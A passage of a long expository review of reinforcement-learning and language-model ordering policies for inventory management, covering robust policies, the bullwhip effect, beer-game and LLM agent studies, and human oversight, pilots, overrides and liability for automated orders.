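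A one-period version shows how cautious this is. Suppose a station has room for 25 batteries and the latest demand was 10. A missing battery costs 9, a leftover one costs 1, and deliveries are free. The worst distribution has a 40 percent chance of 25 customers and a 60 percent chance of none, which gives a mean of 10. On average, each extra battery then saves 9 × 0.4 = 3.6 and costs 1 × 0.6 = 0.6, so the station should fill every slot.

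Leng and colleagues fitted several simpler policies to 48 past observations, then changed the demand process and compared their costs without refitting them. The table shows the average cost per period. Its second policy treats the latest demand as an exact forecast and needs no fitting.

| Change in demand | Robust policy | Latest demand as forecast | Dynamic program assuming independent demand | Fixed base-stock |
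|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 872.9 | 877.3 | 908.6 | 896.2 |
| More variable | 892.5 | 897.5 | 933.1 | 917.2 |
| Much less variable | 818.7 | 812.3 | 840.7 | 840.3 |
| Independent from period to period | 869.8 | 876.4 | 848.9 | 858.6 |

When demand became more variable, the robust policy did best, but it beat the simple forecast rule by only about half a percent. When demand became much less variable, the forecast rule was cheaper. When the latest demand no longer helped predict the next, even a fixed target beat the robust policy, which guards only against a set of distributions centred on the latest observation.

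The policy also limits costs but does not maintain service. When the price of a delivered battery rose from 50 to 90, it relied more on recharging batteries at the station, and the share of demand it met fell from 97.6 to 64.3 percent.

This policy was derived mathematically rather than by reinforcement learning, and its model assumes that batteries arrive immediately. Learned policies can also be trained to be robust. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2026) trains a policy against the worst-case model within a set distance of a reference model. Its inventory example is small, with one product and, again, immediate delivery.

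### Learning during the disruption

In *Two-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Operations*, Cho, Stoll and colleagues (2026) let two policies keep learning while conditions change. In their simulation of a used-car dealer, one PPO policy orders cars each period and another sets a price for each arriving customer. The alternatives were an order-up-to rule with regularly updated targets for ordering, and a fixed markup on the purchase cost for pricing. The table gives total profit in millions of dollars, averaged over 30 random seeds.

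| Shocks | Rule orders, fixed markup | Rule orders, learned prices | Learned orders, fixed markup | Both learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 520.5 | 648.3 | 526.8 | 672.8 |
| Demand only | 517.2 | 667.2 | 522.9 | 677.1 |
| Supply only | 469.5 | 628.2 | 480.1 | 609.2 |
| Demand and supply | 467.3 | 608.7 | 480.0 | 664.7 |

Most of the gain came from pricing. With a fixed markup, learned ordering raised profit by only 1 to 3 percent. Learning both prices and orders helped most clearly when demand and supply shocks came together, earning 9.2 percent more profit than learning prices alone. In a second test, with a combined shock that lasted 300 periods, it earned 11.8 percent more during the shock. A learned ordering policy can contribute little while the supplier can't fill its orders, and when only supply was disrupted, the ordering rule with learned prices had the higher average profit,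 though the difference was within the margin of error.

The figures leave out the first 450 periods (almost nine years if a period is a week), when the learning policies had the least experience. The two learned policies earned more partly by charging more, and they did little to relieve the shortage. During combined shocks they lost 258 sales per period, compared with 261 for the ordering rule with learned prices. A dealer may be content with that, but a pharmacy that raised its prices during a shortage would do harm, even though its higher profit would look like success.

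### Deployed systems in the pandemic

The best-documented failures in early 2020 involved prediction models, not ordering policies. As COVID-19 spread across China around the New Year holiday in January 2020, shoppers bought supplies for the lockdown instead of the usual holiday goods. The blog iworldfind (2020) quotes a manager at Cainiao, Alibaba's logistics division, who said all its forecasts "were no longer accurate". An ordering system that relied on such forecasts would have ordered the wrong goods, whether its ordering rule was a formula or a neural network.

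The US grocery delivery company Instacart used a model to predict which items customers would find in each store. Fortune (2020) reported that a measure of the model's accuracy fell from 93 to 61 percent starting in mid-March 2020, which alerted engineers that they had to retrain it. Instacart later explained that stock in the stores was changing too fast for its model at the time. An online grocer can detect this kind of failure within days because shoppers report missing items immediately, but a mistake in an order with a lead time of several weeks takes much longer to notice.

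In a more encouraging example, Alibaba's ordering algorithms were less prone than human buyers to panic buying during lockdowns. Liu and colleagues attribute this to what the algorithms had learned about suppliers' behaviour, so a supply shortage was fairly close to the conditions they were trained on. The trials began in April 2020, after the first lockdowns in China, so they don't show how a policy trained only on pre-pandemic data would have ordered in the first weeks of the pandemic. Public accounts of how learned ordering policies behaved during shipping crises, such as the 2021 Suez Canal blockage, are hard to find.

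## Several automated agents in one supply chain

When a retailer changes its ordering policy, its supplier faces different demand, even if shoppers buy exactly what they bought before. Orders usually vary more than sales, and each stage further up the chain tends to enlarge the swings. This is the bullwhip effect. *Deepbullwhip* (2026), a simulator for studying it, uses the standard measure:

bullwhip ratio = variance of orders placed / variance of demand received

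For a retailer with a fixed base-stock target, the ratio of the variance of orders to the variance of demand is 1, because each order replaces what customers bought. In 1997, Hau Lee and colleagues traced higher ratios to four operational causes. Firms update their forecasts after each change in demand, order in batches, stock up when prices are low, and order more than they need when they expect the supplier to ration goods.

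Forecasting alone can have a large effect. Suppose a retailer, a wholesaler and a factory each keep enough stock, on hand and on order, for two weeks of demand at the latest rate. Customer demand then rises from 100 to 110 units a week and stays there.

| Week | Customer demand | Retailer's order | Wholesaler's order | Factory's production order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
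| 2 | 110 | 130 | 190 | 370 |
| 3 | 110 | 110 | 70 | 0 |
| 4 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 20 |
| 5 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |

In week 2, the retailer orders 130 units, 110 to replace what it sold and 20 because its target has risen from 200 to 220. The wholesaler treats 130 as the new rate of demand and makes a larger adjustment. A lasting 10 percent rise in sales almost quadruples production for a week and then stops it.

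If demand is independent from week to week, the target covers C weeks, and the forecast is the average of the last p weeks, the ratio for the first stage is

1 + 2C/p + 2C²/p².

With C = 2 and p = 1, as in the table, this is 13. Averaging over ten weeks lowers it to 1.48, but the forecast then takes ten weeks to catch up with a lasting change.

People also cause the bullwhip effect by neglecting goods they have already ordered. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) cites John Sterman's 1989 estimate that players in a supply chain experiment counted only 34 percent of their outstanding orders. Suppose such a player needs 100 extra units, delivery takes four weeks, and the player tries to close the whole gap every week. The player orders 100, still sees a gap of 66 the next week and orders that too, and has ordered about 240 units by the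 time the first 100 arrive. Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue later removed all four operational causes from the experiment, and the bullwhip effect remained.

### The beer game and one learned player

These experiments used the beer game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, each player sees their own stock and their customer's order, then decides how much to order from their supplier. Orders and shipments take time to arrive, the players may not talk, and only the retailer sees customer demand. The team tries to minimise its total cost of holding stock and keeping customers waiting.

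Oroojlooyjadid, Nazari and colleagues (2017), in *A Deep Q-Network for the Beer Game*, trained a network to play one of the four roles. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the future cost of each available action and picks the one with the lowest estimate. In this case, it chose how much to order relative to the incoming order, up to two units more or fewer in the basic test. Its only inputs were its own recent stock, orders and deliveries. After each training game, the program adjusted the network's scores according to the whole team's cost, so that it wouldn't learn to save money at its teammates' expense.

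When the other three players followed the best base-stock policy, the team's cost was on average 2.3 percent above the optimum of 2.07 per period. In another test, the teammates followed a formula that Sterman had fitted to human behaviour. When all four players used this formula, the team's cost was 45.13. The table shows the cost after replacing one player.

| Replaced player | Base-stock in this role | DQN in this role |
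|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 36.52 | 35.14 |
| Warehouse | 33.27 | 25.72 |
| Distributor | 33.04 | 18.25 |
| Manufacturer | 31.52 | 6.64 |

The learned manufacturer reduced the total by 85 percent. But the base-stock players kept the targets that are best when everyone follows a base-stock policy, which were zero for the distributor and manufacturer, and the researchers did not retune them for erratic teammates. The table therefore shows that one well-adapted player can steady a badly run chain, but not that this player has to be a neural network.

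Results were weaker on harder versions of the game. With base-stock teammates and demand between 0 and 8 units, the DQN teams had costs 12.6 percent higher than the all-base-stock team. With teammates who ordered at random, the DQN did about 6 percent worse than a base-stock player under the same demand. Tuning the first set of networks took 140 training runs and about 329 days of processor time, but reusing parts of a trained network for a new role or new costs made later training about 17 times faster.

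### Several learners at once

Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues left teams of learners for later work, and explained why simply training four separate networks would fail. In the basic game, every player pays to hold stock but only the retailer pays for shortages, so a wholesaler that minimised its own cost would order nothing.

Even with sensible rewards, learners can disrupt one another's training. Suppose a wholesaler's network learns to serve a retailer that orders about 100 units every week. The retailer's network then learns that ordering 200 every other week earns more reward. The wholesaler's estimates are now wrong. Its network adapts by keeping more stock, which makes deliveries to the retailer more reliable and changes the retailer's best policy again. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists instability, oscillation and failure to converge among the possible results. For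 each learner, the same order in the same state no longer has the same consequences, so an ordinary MDP does not describe its problem.

The usual remedy is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, a critic estimates

Q(s, a₁, …, aₙ),

the value of the complete state s and the actions of all n agents, so it can take a change in one agent's orders into account when it scores another's. After training, each agent acts on its own information and doesn't need the critic. Firms would have to share data during training, which competitors may refuse to do. (Barati and Hu avoided the problem in gym-invmgmt by giving one controller all the orders, so that coordination failures would not affect the comparison of methods.)

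Inside one company, each agent may manage the stock of one product and compete with the others for storage space. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Shared Resources for Inventory Management* (2022) trains each product's policy in its own small simulator, which replays the other products' recorded use of the shared space, so their behaviour stays fixed while the policy learns. With five products, the method's final results were no better than the alternatives', but it needed less data. With up to 1,000 products, it beat separate PPO learners that adapted to one another in a joint simulation.

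Giving all agents a single policy doesn't always help. *Collaborating in a competitive world* (Wang, Wang and Sobey, 2025) compares one policy for both a factory and a retailer with a separate policy for each. When demand was high, the single policy earned 2,406 per run with the SAC algorithm, against 1,891 for separate policies. With PPO, the single policy earned less, at 1,271 against 1,754. The single SAC policy kept the retailer's stock almost constantly at its limit, because a missing unit cost 140 and an excess one only 1. Only the separate policies reduced the bullwhip effect, so a more profitable chain can still have larger swings in its orders.

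### When sharing information helps

In an experiment described in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), Croson and Donohue found that sharing stock levels reduces the bullwhip effect among human players but does not remove it. Among learned agents, the effect of sharing depends on their rewards. In *Sharing is caring*, Wang, Wang and Sobey (2026) let the factory report its stock truthfully, report a random number, or say nothing. Each agent maximised either its own profit alone or its own profit minus a penalty when the other ran out of stock. The table gives the agents' combined profit, excluding that penalty.

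| Demand and reward | No report | True report | False report |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, own profit | 1,323 | 1,317 | 1,335 |
| High, with penalty | 1,262 | 1,195 | 1,312 |
| Low, own profit | −52 | −119 | −145 |
| Low, with penalty | 8 | 22 | −145 |

True reports raised combined profit only when demand was low and the agents shared responsibility for shortages. Even then, the factory's profit rose from 5 to 110 while the retailer's fell from 3 to −88. The paper's conclusion that truth benefits both sides rests on a comparison with agents that neither shared information nor paid the penalty, so it combines the effects of the two changes. The differences under high demand are small, and the paper gives no margins of error for them. The model also has no delivery lead time, which removes one of the main reasons to know a supplier's stock in advance.

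### Language models that place orders

Large language models can choose orders from a written description of the situation, without any training on inventory. Three studies from 2026 put one in charge of every firm in a chain. Only one of the studies, discussed in the next subsection, trained a model on the task by reinforcement learning. The other models were used as released. The models in all three studies chose the order quantities themselves, whereas the small language model in gym-invmgmt only set the parameters of a rule.

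*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) tested three small untrained models: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna. Customers wanted about 12 units per period, unmet demand was lost, and orders took three periods to arrive. In half of the games, a fire stopped the supplier's production for three periods. The retailer's order variance was 7 to 25 times the variance of customer demand with the models, compared with 6 to 7 times with a base-stock rule that used a changing forecast. At the supplier, the top of the chain, order variance was 13 to 179 times that of customer demand with the models and 41 to 120 times with the rule.

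Customers noticed little of this, because every model met at least 94 percent of demand in every game. A firm that monitored only how much customer demand it met would have missed the swings further up the supply chain.

Much of the variation came from ordering in batches. A typical GPT-6 Luna retailer ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units. These orders have a variance of about 91. If demand is equally likely to be any whole number from 9 to 15, its variance is 4, so the variance of the orders is about 23 times that of demand. Batches make sense when each order carries a fixed cost, but this game had none.

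The measurements were unreliable, however. When Amar repeated games with the same model and the same customer demand, one ratio at the supplier changed from 8 to 134. The program had also recorded failed calls to the models as orders for zero units, which looked like batching. When Amar reran the games for the two affected models, the failures fell to 8 of 576 decisions, and both models still amplified demand. Three demand sequences were too few, though, to show how any model responds to a fire. A keyword search of the shared message board found no proposals for illicit side payments, but it could have missed some, and the agents knew that the game recorded violations.

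### Training a language model on the beer game

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) also found large differences between identical runs. Orders from a team of untrained Qwen-3 4B agents varied even when customer demand was fixed at four units a week, and the variation increased over time and further up the chain. Taking the most common answer from 10 or even 100 attempts at each decision did not solve the problem.

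Their mathematical model explains how small errors accumulate. If an agent sets today's target one unit too high and corrects it tomorrow, today's order is one unit too large and tomorrow's one too small. An independent error with variance σ² in each target therefore adds 2σ² to the variance of orders. Each later stage multiplies the variance it receives by at least

Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ),

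where θ is the number of periods the target covers and λ is the weight of the latest observation in the forecast. With θ = 5 and λ = 0.1, Γ is about 2.26. After four stages, the variance is at least 2σ² × (1 + 2.26 + 2.26² + 2.26³), or about 40σ². Target errors with a standard deviation of one unit then make factory orders vary with a standard deviation of more than six, even though customer demand never changes. The model allows negative orders, so real chains will differ somewhat.

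The researchers then trained Qwen-3 4B with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Like the method JD.com used to fine-tune its policy, GRPO compares sampled decisions with one another and needs no critic. Copies of the model played all four roles in a group of games. The program scored each order by comparing that player's costs from that week to the end of the game with the average for the same role and week across the group.

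The agents trained on random demand and were tested on the classic pattern of four units a week for four weeks and eight a week after that. The table covers 30 runs of 25 weeks each.

| Model | Average cost | Standard deviation / average | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, untrained | 3,927 | 45% | 8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, untrained | 4,026 | 52% | 8,912 |
| Qwen-3 4B, untrained | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
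| Qwen-3 4B, untrained, with spending cap | about 1,240 | 12% | about 1,570 |
| Qwen-3 4B, trained | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

Training cut the average cost by 40 percent and the highest cost by more than half. A spending cap achieved part of these reductions without training, but it was set at twice total customer demand, which a real firm would have to forecast.

Training a separate model for each role on that role's own costs made the team perform worse than the untrained team. Long and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of system-wide feedback. Yet the successful version in the table also scored each order by that role's own later costs. The clear difference was that it trained one shared model on the experience of all four roles. This suggests that sharing experience may matter more than scoring orders by the whole team's costs, though separate firms would find either difficult.

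When the agents used untrained models, telling every agent the current customer demand lowered costs by 7 to 38 percent. Adding five weeks of demand history and an analysis of demand volatility helped the older GPT-4o mini, but the more advanced models did worse with this extra information than with current demand alone.

Whether these agents outperform people depends on the model and on which student teams it is compared with. In the 20-week game, untrained GPT-5 mini incurred costs of 2,142, a third less than the student average of 3,207 but more than the median team's 1,735. Four student teams with very high costs raised the average. The best configuration of the Qwen model incurred costs of 652, slightly below the best student team's 695.5. (The cost table labels this model Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, while the text calls it Qwen-3 4B.) The study compares its agents with students rather than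 with a base-stock rule, so it doesn't show that a firm should prefer a language model to a formula.

### A storm warning

The typhoon study by Joo and colleagues includes such a rule. An importer receives goods through a port that may close for three days. On day 11, all four firms learn that the chance of closure is 50 percent. On day 15 an update changes it to 70 or 30 percent, and on day 17 the port closes or stays open. The importer can act on the warning and still get goods through before a closure only if it orders on day 11 or 12.

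A closure reduces the importer's supply by about 12 units, so the expected loss is six units when the probability of closure is 50 percent. The best simple response was to raise the importer's target by half the expected loss and leave the other firms' targets unchanged, which lowered expected cost by about 1 percent. The next table shows what four untrained models did over ten demand sequences. For the case where the update raised the probability of closure, the middle column gives the ratio of the models' extra orders to those of a rule that adds the full expected loss to the importer's target.

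| Model in all four firms | Cost above order-up-to rule, normal weather | Extra orders after warning | Change in expected cost from warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 4% | 0.89 | +17.0 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 16% | 1.84 | +26.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44% | 3.34 | +61.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 77% | 2.36 | +169.4 |

The warning raised average cost for every model, though only the increases for Opus and Sonnet were statistically significant. Sonnet lost the most, which the number of extra orders doesn't explain. Its agents placed most of their extra orders too late and took little account of goods already on the way. Sterman found a weaker form of this neglect in people. All the models ran with low reasoning effort and a single wording of the instructions, so other settings might produce better orders.

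In normal weather, all four models' orders varied less than customer demand, unlike in MANGO Arena. The two studies used different models, but they also used different demand. Daily demand in the typhoon study ranges from 0 to 8 units, with a mean of 4 and a variance of 6.7. An agent that ordered 8 units every other day would have a bullwhip ratio (order variance divided by demand variance) of 2.4. In MANGO Arena, where demand has a mean of 12 and a variance of about 4, ordering 24 units every other period would give a ratio of 36. The bullwhip ratio is therefore a poor way to compare agents across games with different demand.

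### Similar policies competing for the same goods

The typhoon study also shows most clearly that a response can be harmless when one firm adopts it but costly when every firm does. When the order-up-to rule added the full expected loss only at the importer, expected cost barely changed. When all four firms used the same formula, cost rose by about 10 percent, because the retailer and wholesaler drew stock away from the importer just before its supply stopped. The Sonnet chain had the same problem more severely. In the case where the port closed after the update had raised the probability, the warning tripled the importer's backlog.

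Buyers competing for a scarce product can create a similar problem. Joo and colleagues cite a simulated drug market in which early shortage alerts more than doubled stockpiling by language-model buyers. Total supply hardly changed, so extra stock for one buyer left less for the others.

Whether this would happen among real firms that buy their ordering software from the same company is conjecture, but simple arithmetic shows why it could matter. If n firms place orders with standard deviation σ and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their total is

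n × σ² × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

Suppose ten retailers each order 100 units a week on average, with a standard deviation of 20, from a supplier that can deliver 1,100 a week. If their orders are independent, the total has a standard deviation of 63 and exceeds the supplier's capacity in about 6 percent of weeks. At a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation is 148 and shortages occur in about 25 percent of weeks, although no retailer would see anything unusual in its own orders.

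Holidays, storms and shared forecasts already make human buyers order at the same time. Identical software might add to this by making the same mistake everywhere at once, but these studies can't measure how much. Joo and colleagues always used one model for the whole chain and had no mixed chain for comparison. Long and colleagues got their best results from four copies of one model trained together, so similarity can also help agents coordinate.

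Rationing could make the problem worse. If a supplier divides scarce goods in proportion to orders, a policy trained on past deliveries may learn to order 200 units in order to receive 100. Once every buyer does this, the supplier receives orders for twice the real demand and may expand production to meet demand that doesn't exist. A supplier can remove this incentive by dividing goods according to past sales instead of current orders. Within a single company, the storage prices that Eisenach and colleagues tested at Amazon serve a similar purpose, because one planner can see the total and raise the price before the warehouse fills. Independent firms that share a supplier have no such planner, and none can tell from its own records whether the others are about to place the same order.

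## Human oversight, rollout and responsibility

A new ordering policy can run for weeks before anyone sees its results, because the first goods it orders arrive only after the lead time. Controls therefore have to catch bad orders before they affect the stock on the shelves.

### Parallel runs, pilots and alerts

The cheapest control is a parallel run, in which the new policy computes an order for every product while the old rule places the real orders. This catches missing data, orders in the wrong units and quantities that no planner would accept, but it can misrepresent how much the policy would buy. In the running example, with demand of exactly 100 a week, the old rule has a target of 557 and orders 100 every week. A new policy with a target of 600 would order 143 once and then 100 a week. In a parallel run it proposes 143 every week, because the old rule keeps returning the inventory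 position to 557. A parallel run is also unlikely to reveal the runaway orders that Maggiar and colleagues found at unusual stock levels, because the old rule rarely lets stock reach those levels.

A limited pilot tests the policy on real orders for a small share of products. Alibaba, for example, began with 10 percent of its international products. If orders take four weeks to arrive, an eight-week pilot includes only four weeks of sales from stock that the new policy ordered. Small pilots also miss rare faults. If the policy goes badly wrong for one product-warehouse pair in 10,000, a pilot with 1,000 pairs has about a 10 percent chance of including such a pair, while a rollout to a million pairs would include about 100.

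Alerts should track orders as well as empty shelves. Suppose a fault makes the policy order 60 units a week instead of 100, starting in week 1. The first short delivery arrives in week 5 and the shelf runs out in week 6. If planners notice only then and correct the orders in week 7, the extra goods arrive in week 11, after the shop has lost 183 sales. The inventory position falls much sooner, to 517 in the first week and 477 in the second. With an alert at 500, planners can correct the order in week 3, and the shop loses only 23 sales.

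Sensitive alerts create work for planners, however. If 0.1 percent of a million pairs trigger a false alarm at each review, planners have 1,000 false alarms to check, which takes 50 hours at three minutes each.

### Caps, approval and going back

An order cap stops a single absurd order but not a series of moderately bad ones. With a cap of 150 units, the policy can still order 50 unwanted units every week and have 200 on order before the first arrive. A cap on total outstanding orders limits this. Other faults are visible only in totals. A policy that orders 10 percent too much of everything may pass every check on individual products while raising the company's purchasing bill by a tenth.

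A firm can also send unusual orders to a planner for approval. This suits products whose demand rises during festivals or promotions, when a fixed cap would block sensible orders. The approval rule has to cover unusually small orders as well as large ones. Waiting for approval can make an order miss the supplier's weekly deadline and arrive a week late.

Returning to the old rule stops new mistakes but, like the fallback algorithms for exploration, does nothing about goods already on the way. Whether the company can cancel outstanding orders depends on its supplier contracts. The switch also works only if someone has kept the old system's data and forecasts up to date.

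Retraining makes monitoring harder still. If a company retrains every six weeks, as Alibaba aims to, and an imported product takes 60 days to arrive, the company replaces each version of the policy before that version's first orders for that product arrive. A good month may then be due to a version that is no longer in use. As a partial remedy, the company can run the old and new versions on the same stock records before the switch and have planners examine the products whose orders differ most.

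### When overrides help

Alerts and approvals depend on the judgment of the people who respond to them. Most of the evidence on that judgment comes from conventional software, not reinforcement learning.

*In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (George Mason University, 2021) describes a 12-month randomised experiment that Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha ran at a US car-parts retailer. An algorithm flagged underperforming products for removal from stores, and buyers rejected more than half of its recommendations. The retailer followed the buyers' decisions in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random. Across more than 30,000 products, the stores that followed the buyers were 5.77 percent less profitable. But for new products, the buyers' decisions raised profit by more than 23 percent. New products have little sales history, and buyers could ask suppliers how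 those products were selling elsewhere. The experiment covered which products to carry, not how many units to order.

A later experiment at a spare-parts chain let merchants change the demand forecast used by an inventory algorithm instead of overriding its decision. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports that profit was 4.92 percent higher than with full automation. The two experiments differ in other ways, but they suggest that people may help more by giving an algorithm information than by replacing its answer.

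The gains were uneven. In the study's *Web Appendix*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele divide 17,476 products into ten groups by gross margin. The top two groups account for 97 percent of the net gain, and in three of the lower groups the merchants' changes reduced profit. Reviewing only the top 30 percent of products would have produced slightly more profit than reviewing all of them, but the researchers could identify that cut-off only after the experiment.

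The appendix also gives a condition for when an adjustment improves a forecast. Let ε be the algorithm's error and η the person's adjustment. The variance of the new error is

var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 × cov(ε, η),

so the adjustment helps only if cov(ε, η) is below −var(η)/2. (This leaves aside any constant bias.) Suppose the algorithm's errors have a standard deviation of 20 and a planner's adjustments have a standard deviation of 10. If the adjustments are unrelated to the errors, the variance rises from 400 to 500. At a correlation of −0.25, the planner's information exactly offsets the added noise. At −0.5, the variance falls to 300. A planner can therefore know something useful and still make the forecast worse. In the experiment, the adjustments added 2,361 to the variance and removed 4,130.

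### Biased orders in supermarkets

Staff sometimes override a system because they misread the same sales records that can make a simulator inaccurate. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* analyses 20,787 ordering decisions for packaged meat and ready-made meals in three European supermarkets. In 8.6 percent of these decisions, or about 16 percent of those in which the system proposed an order, staff ordered less than it proposed. If a product had sold out in the past week, they were 1.9 percentage points more likely to cut its order, apparently because they mistook low sales for low demand, the same mistake that shrank the strawberry grocer's orders.

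In the study's model, the chance of a stockout is 37 percent after an order is cut for a product that recently sold out, compared with 15 percent after a cut for one that didn't. Much of this difference arises because products that recently sold out tend to sell out again anyway. But in the model, cutting an order also does more harm than usual after a stockout.

The researchers then used data from two other stores to simulate software that blocks certain cuts. Staff at those stores had made 842 cuts, 154 of which led to stockouts.

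| Cuts blocked | Number | Stockouts after cuts avoided | Extra profit from sales | Extra holding cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller than average | 549 | 72% | 0.60% | 4.10% |
| Larger than average | 293 | 28% | 1.34% | 3.58% |
| After a recent stockout | 128 | 33% | 1.05% | 1.02% |

Profit per unit was about four times the holding cost, so the last rule would have earned roughly four times what it cost. Blocking small cuts would have prevented the most stockouts but lost money. The simulation leaves out customers who buy a similar product when their first choice is out of stock, so it may overstate the benefits.

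Other overrides correct something the software leaves out. Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, studied 19,417 product-store combinations. Managers regularly moved orders from busy days to quieter ones, which spread out the unpacking and shelving work that the software ignored. The researchers built a method that learned from these changes and balanced the workload better than the managers did, with similar stock levels. If staff keep making the same change to a learned policy's orders, its reward may lack a cost they know about.

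People don't always intervene where they can help most. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment, found that store managers followed the algorithm least when it was most precise and most when it was least precise, which is roughly the opposite of what a firm would want. The researchers suggest that managers trust themselves with easy products and defer to the system on hard ones.

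Whether an adjustment raises or lowers a forecast is only a rough guide to its quality. Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments helped for just over half of products. Upward adjustments were more likely to do harm, while downward ones, particularly large ones, usually helped. The supermarket study is an exception, but a firm can recognise such cases in advance because it knows which products have just sold out.

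### Deciding every order or giving guidance

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much authority people should keep. In a classroom experiment, 69 participants each managed three products, and the work was split differently between the person and the algorithms for each product. The algorithms were a capped base-stock formula and a language model that could change the formula's orders. Higher scores mean more profit.

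| Who chose the orders | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person advised by the formula | 0.466 |
| Language model advised by the formula | 0.482 |
| The same language model, with human guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| Person advised by the language model | 0.534 |

People improved results when they made the final decision each period, but not when they only gave occasional guidance. In one game, some orders never arrived, and the formula kept counting them as stock on the way. The language model did not always detect this, and participants often corrected for it by ordering more. A learned policy that relies on the same faulty records could make the same mistake.

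However, the participants could give each product their full attention. A planner responsible for 10,000 products can't review every order, so the result is stronger evidence for closely reviewing a few important products than for having a human approve every order.

### A planner and a learned policy for a medicine

*Drug Inventory Control* (Stranieri, Archetti and colleagues, 2024) compares reinforcement learning with a human planner in a simulation of the supply of a perishable drug sold by Bristol Myers Squibb. Orders took 12 months to arrive, the drug expired after 12 months in stock, and up to a tenth of each delivery was unusable. The human policy was a standard planning calculation adjusted by an experienced manager. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, earned an average profit of 29,249 over 1,000 simulated runs, 11 percent more than the human policy's 26,367.

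PPO saved money mainly by holding less stock. The human policy kept more than 100 units available and met all demand, while PPO fell short by up to 10 units in the final peak. Stranieri and colleagues note that drug companies would generally rather pay for extra storage than fail to meet patients' demand. The reward did not fully reflect this preference, since the penalty for each missing unit was only 10, on top of the lost sale at a price of 30.

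A higher penalty could reverse the ranking. If PPO left 50 units of demand unmet over the four years that counted, its lead would disappear at a penalty of about 68 per unit. PPO might then learn to hold more stock, but the published result doesn't show that it makes better decisions than the planner by the planner's own standards. The study also didn't test a base-stock rule with a lower safety margin, which might have saved much of the same storage cost.

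### Orders that staff can read

DeepStock's structure helps staff check an order. In the earlier example, the policy ordered 80 units because its target was 530 and 450 units were already in stock or on the way. The short-term demand forecast, multiplied by 3, contributed 360 units to that target. A planner who knows that the forecast includes a cancelled promotion can see why the order is too high. The planner still can't see why the multiplier was 3 rather than 2, because it comes from a network that can have billions of parameters.

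Making an algorithm easier to understand can also encourage bad overrides. Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* describes an experiment at Tapestry, the fashion company that owns Coach. Staff deciding which products to send to stores received advice based on a weighted average of the past three weeks' sales for half of their decisions, and advice from a harder-to-understand machine-learning model for the other half. They overruled the simple method more often, and where the two methods performed about equally well, these overrides led to more stockouts and lower revenue. Staff also knew that colleagues had helped develop and test the complex model, so its opacity was only part of the reason they trusted it.

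Showing staff an algorithm's past results may be more useful than explaining its calculations. *Can Providing Algorithmic Performance Information Facilitate Humans' Inventory Ordering Behaviors?* reports two field experiments in which this information improved managers' orders. Examples of poor performance helped more than examples of good performance. The benefit was greatest for products with low sales and uncertain demand, and for managers who had been doing badly.

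Most managers at the clothing chain Zara were more likely to depart from a pricing tool's advice when they had too many recommendations to check, according to IESE Insight. Clearer feedback on revenue increased adherence among the managers who had overridden the tool most often.

### Upkeep and the division of authority

A learned policy also needs people who can maintain it. Alibaba's earlier system needed a dedicated team of algorithm scientists, partly because each product group had its own model and data preparation, as Xie and colleagues explain. DeepStock's single model reduces this work, but a fault in it can affect every product at once rather than just one group.

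Supply-chain software differs in how it divides authority between people and algorithms. In the supermarket study, the system proposed every order, and one employee per product group in each store confirmed or changed it. The same software can block certain changes or warn the employee first. By contrast, Alibaba has used a system in which the algorithm's order is final.

Newer products add language models that draft plans and suggest corrections. The developers of one such assistant claim in *Rethinking Supply Chain Planning* (2025) that it cut weekly data work by about 40 percent and raised stock availability by 2 to 3 percent in real replenishment. The availability gain is measured against the previous level, so other changes could explain part of it. A firm can use such an assistant to save planners' time without giving it authority to buy.

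### Who pays for a bad order

A retailer generally has to honour the orders its system sends, whether an employee or a neural network chose the quantity. It can recover the loss from a bad order from its software supplier only if their contract or the general law allows it, and such contracts often limit the supplier's liability. A company that built its own policy has no supplier to claim from. Some losses result from management decisions, such as when managers set a low penalty for stockouts and the policy, working as specified, lets products run out.

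The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim compensation for injury, damage to private property and loss of data, so a retailer can't use it to recover the cost of unsold stock. Sellers of essential goods may have separate duties. For example, EU medicines law requires manufacturers and distributors to maintain continuous supplies within the limits of their responsibilities, and using an algorithm does not remove that duty.

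*Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, mentions two well-known failures of automated pricing: a textbook priced at $23 million, and thousands of products on sale for a penny, which cost some small sellers up to £100,000. The textbook's price rose because two sellers' programs each set their price based on the other's. Neither case involved reinforcement learning or stock orders. An ordering mistake is harder for outsiders to see than a wrong price on a website, and companies have no general duty to report one, so published incidents are a poor measure of how often ordering mistakes happen.

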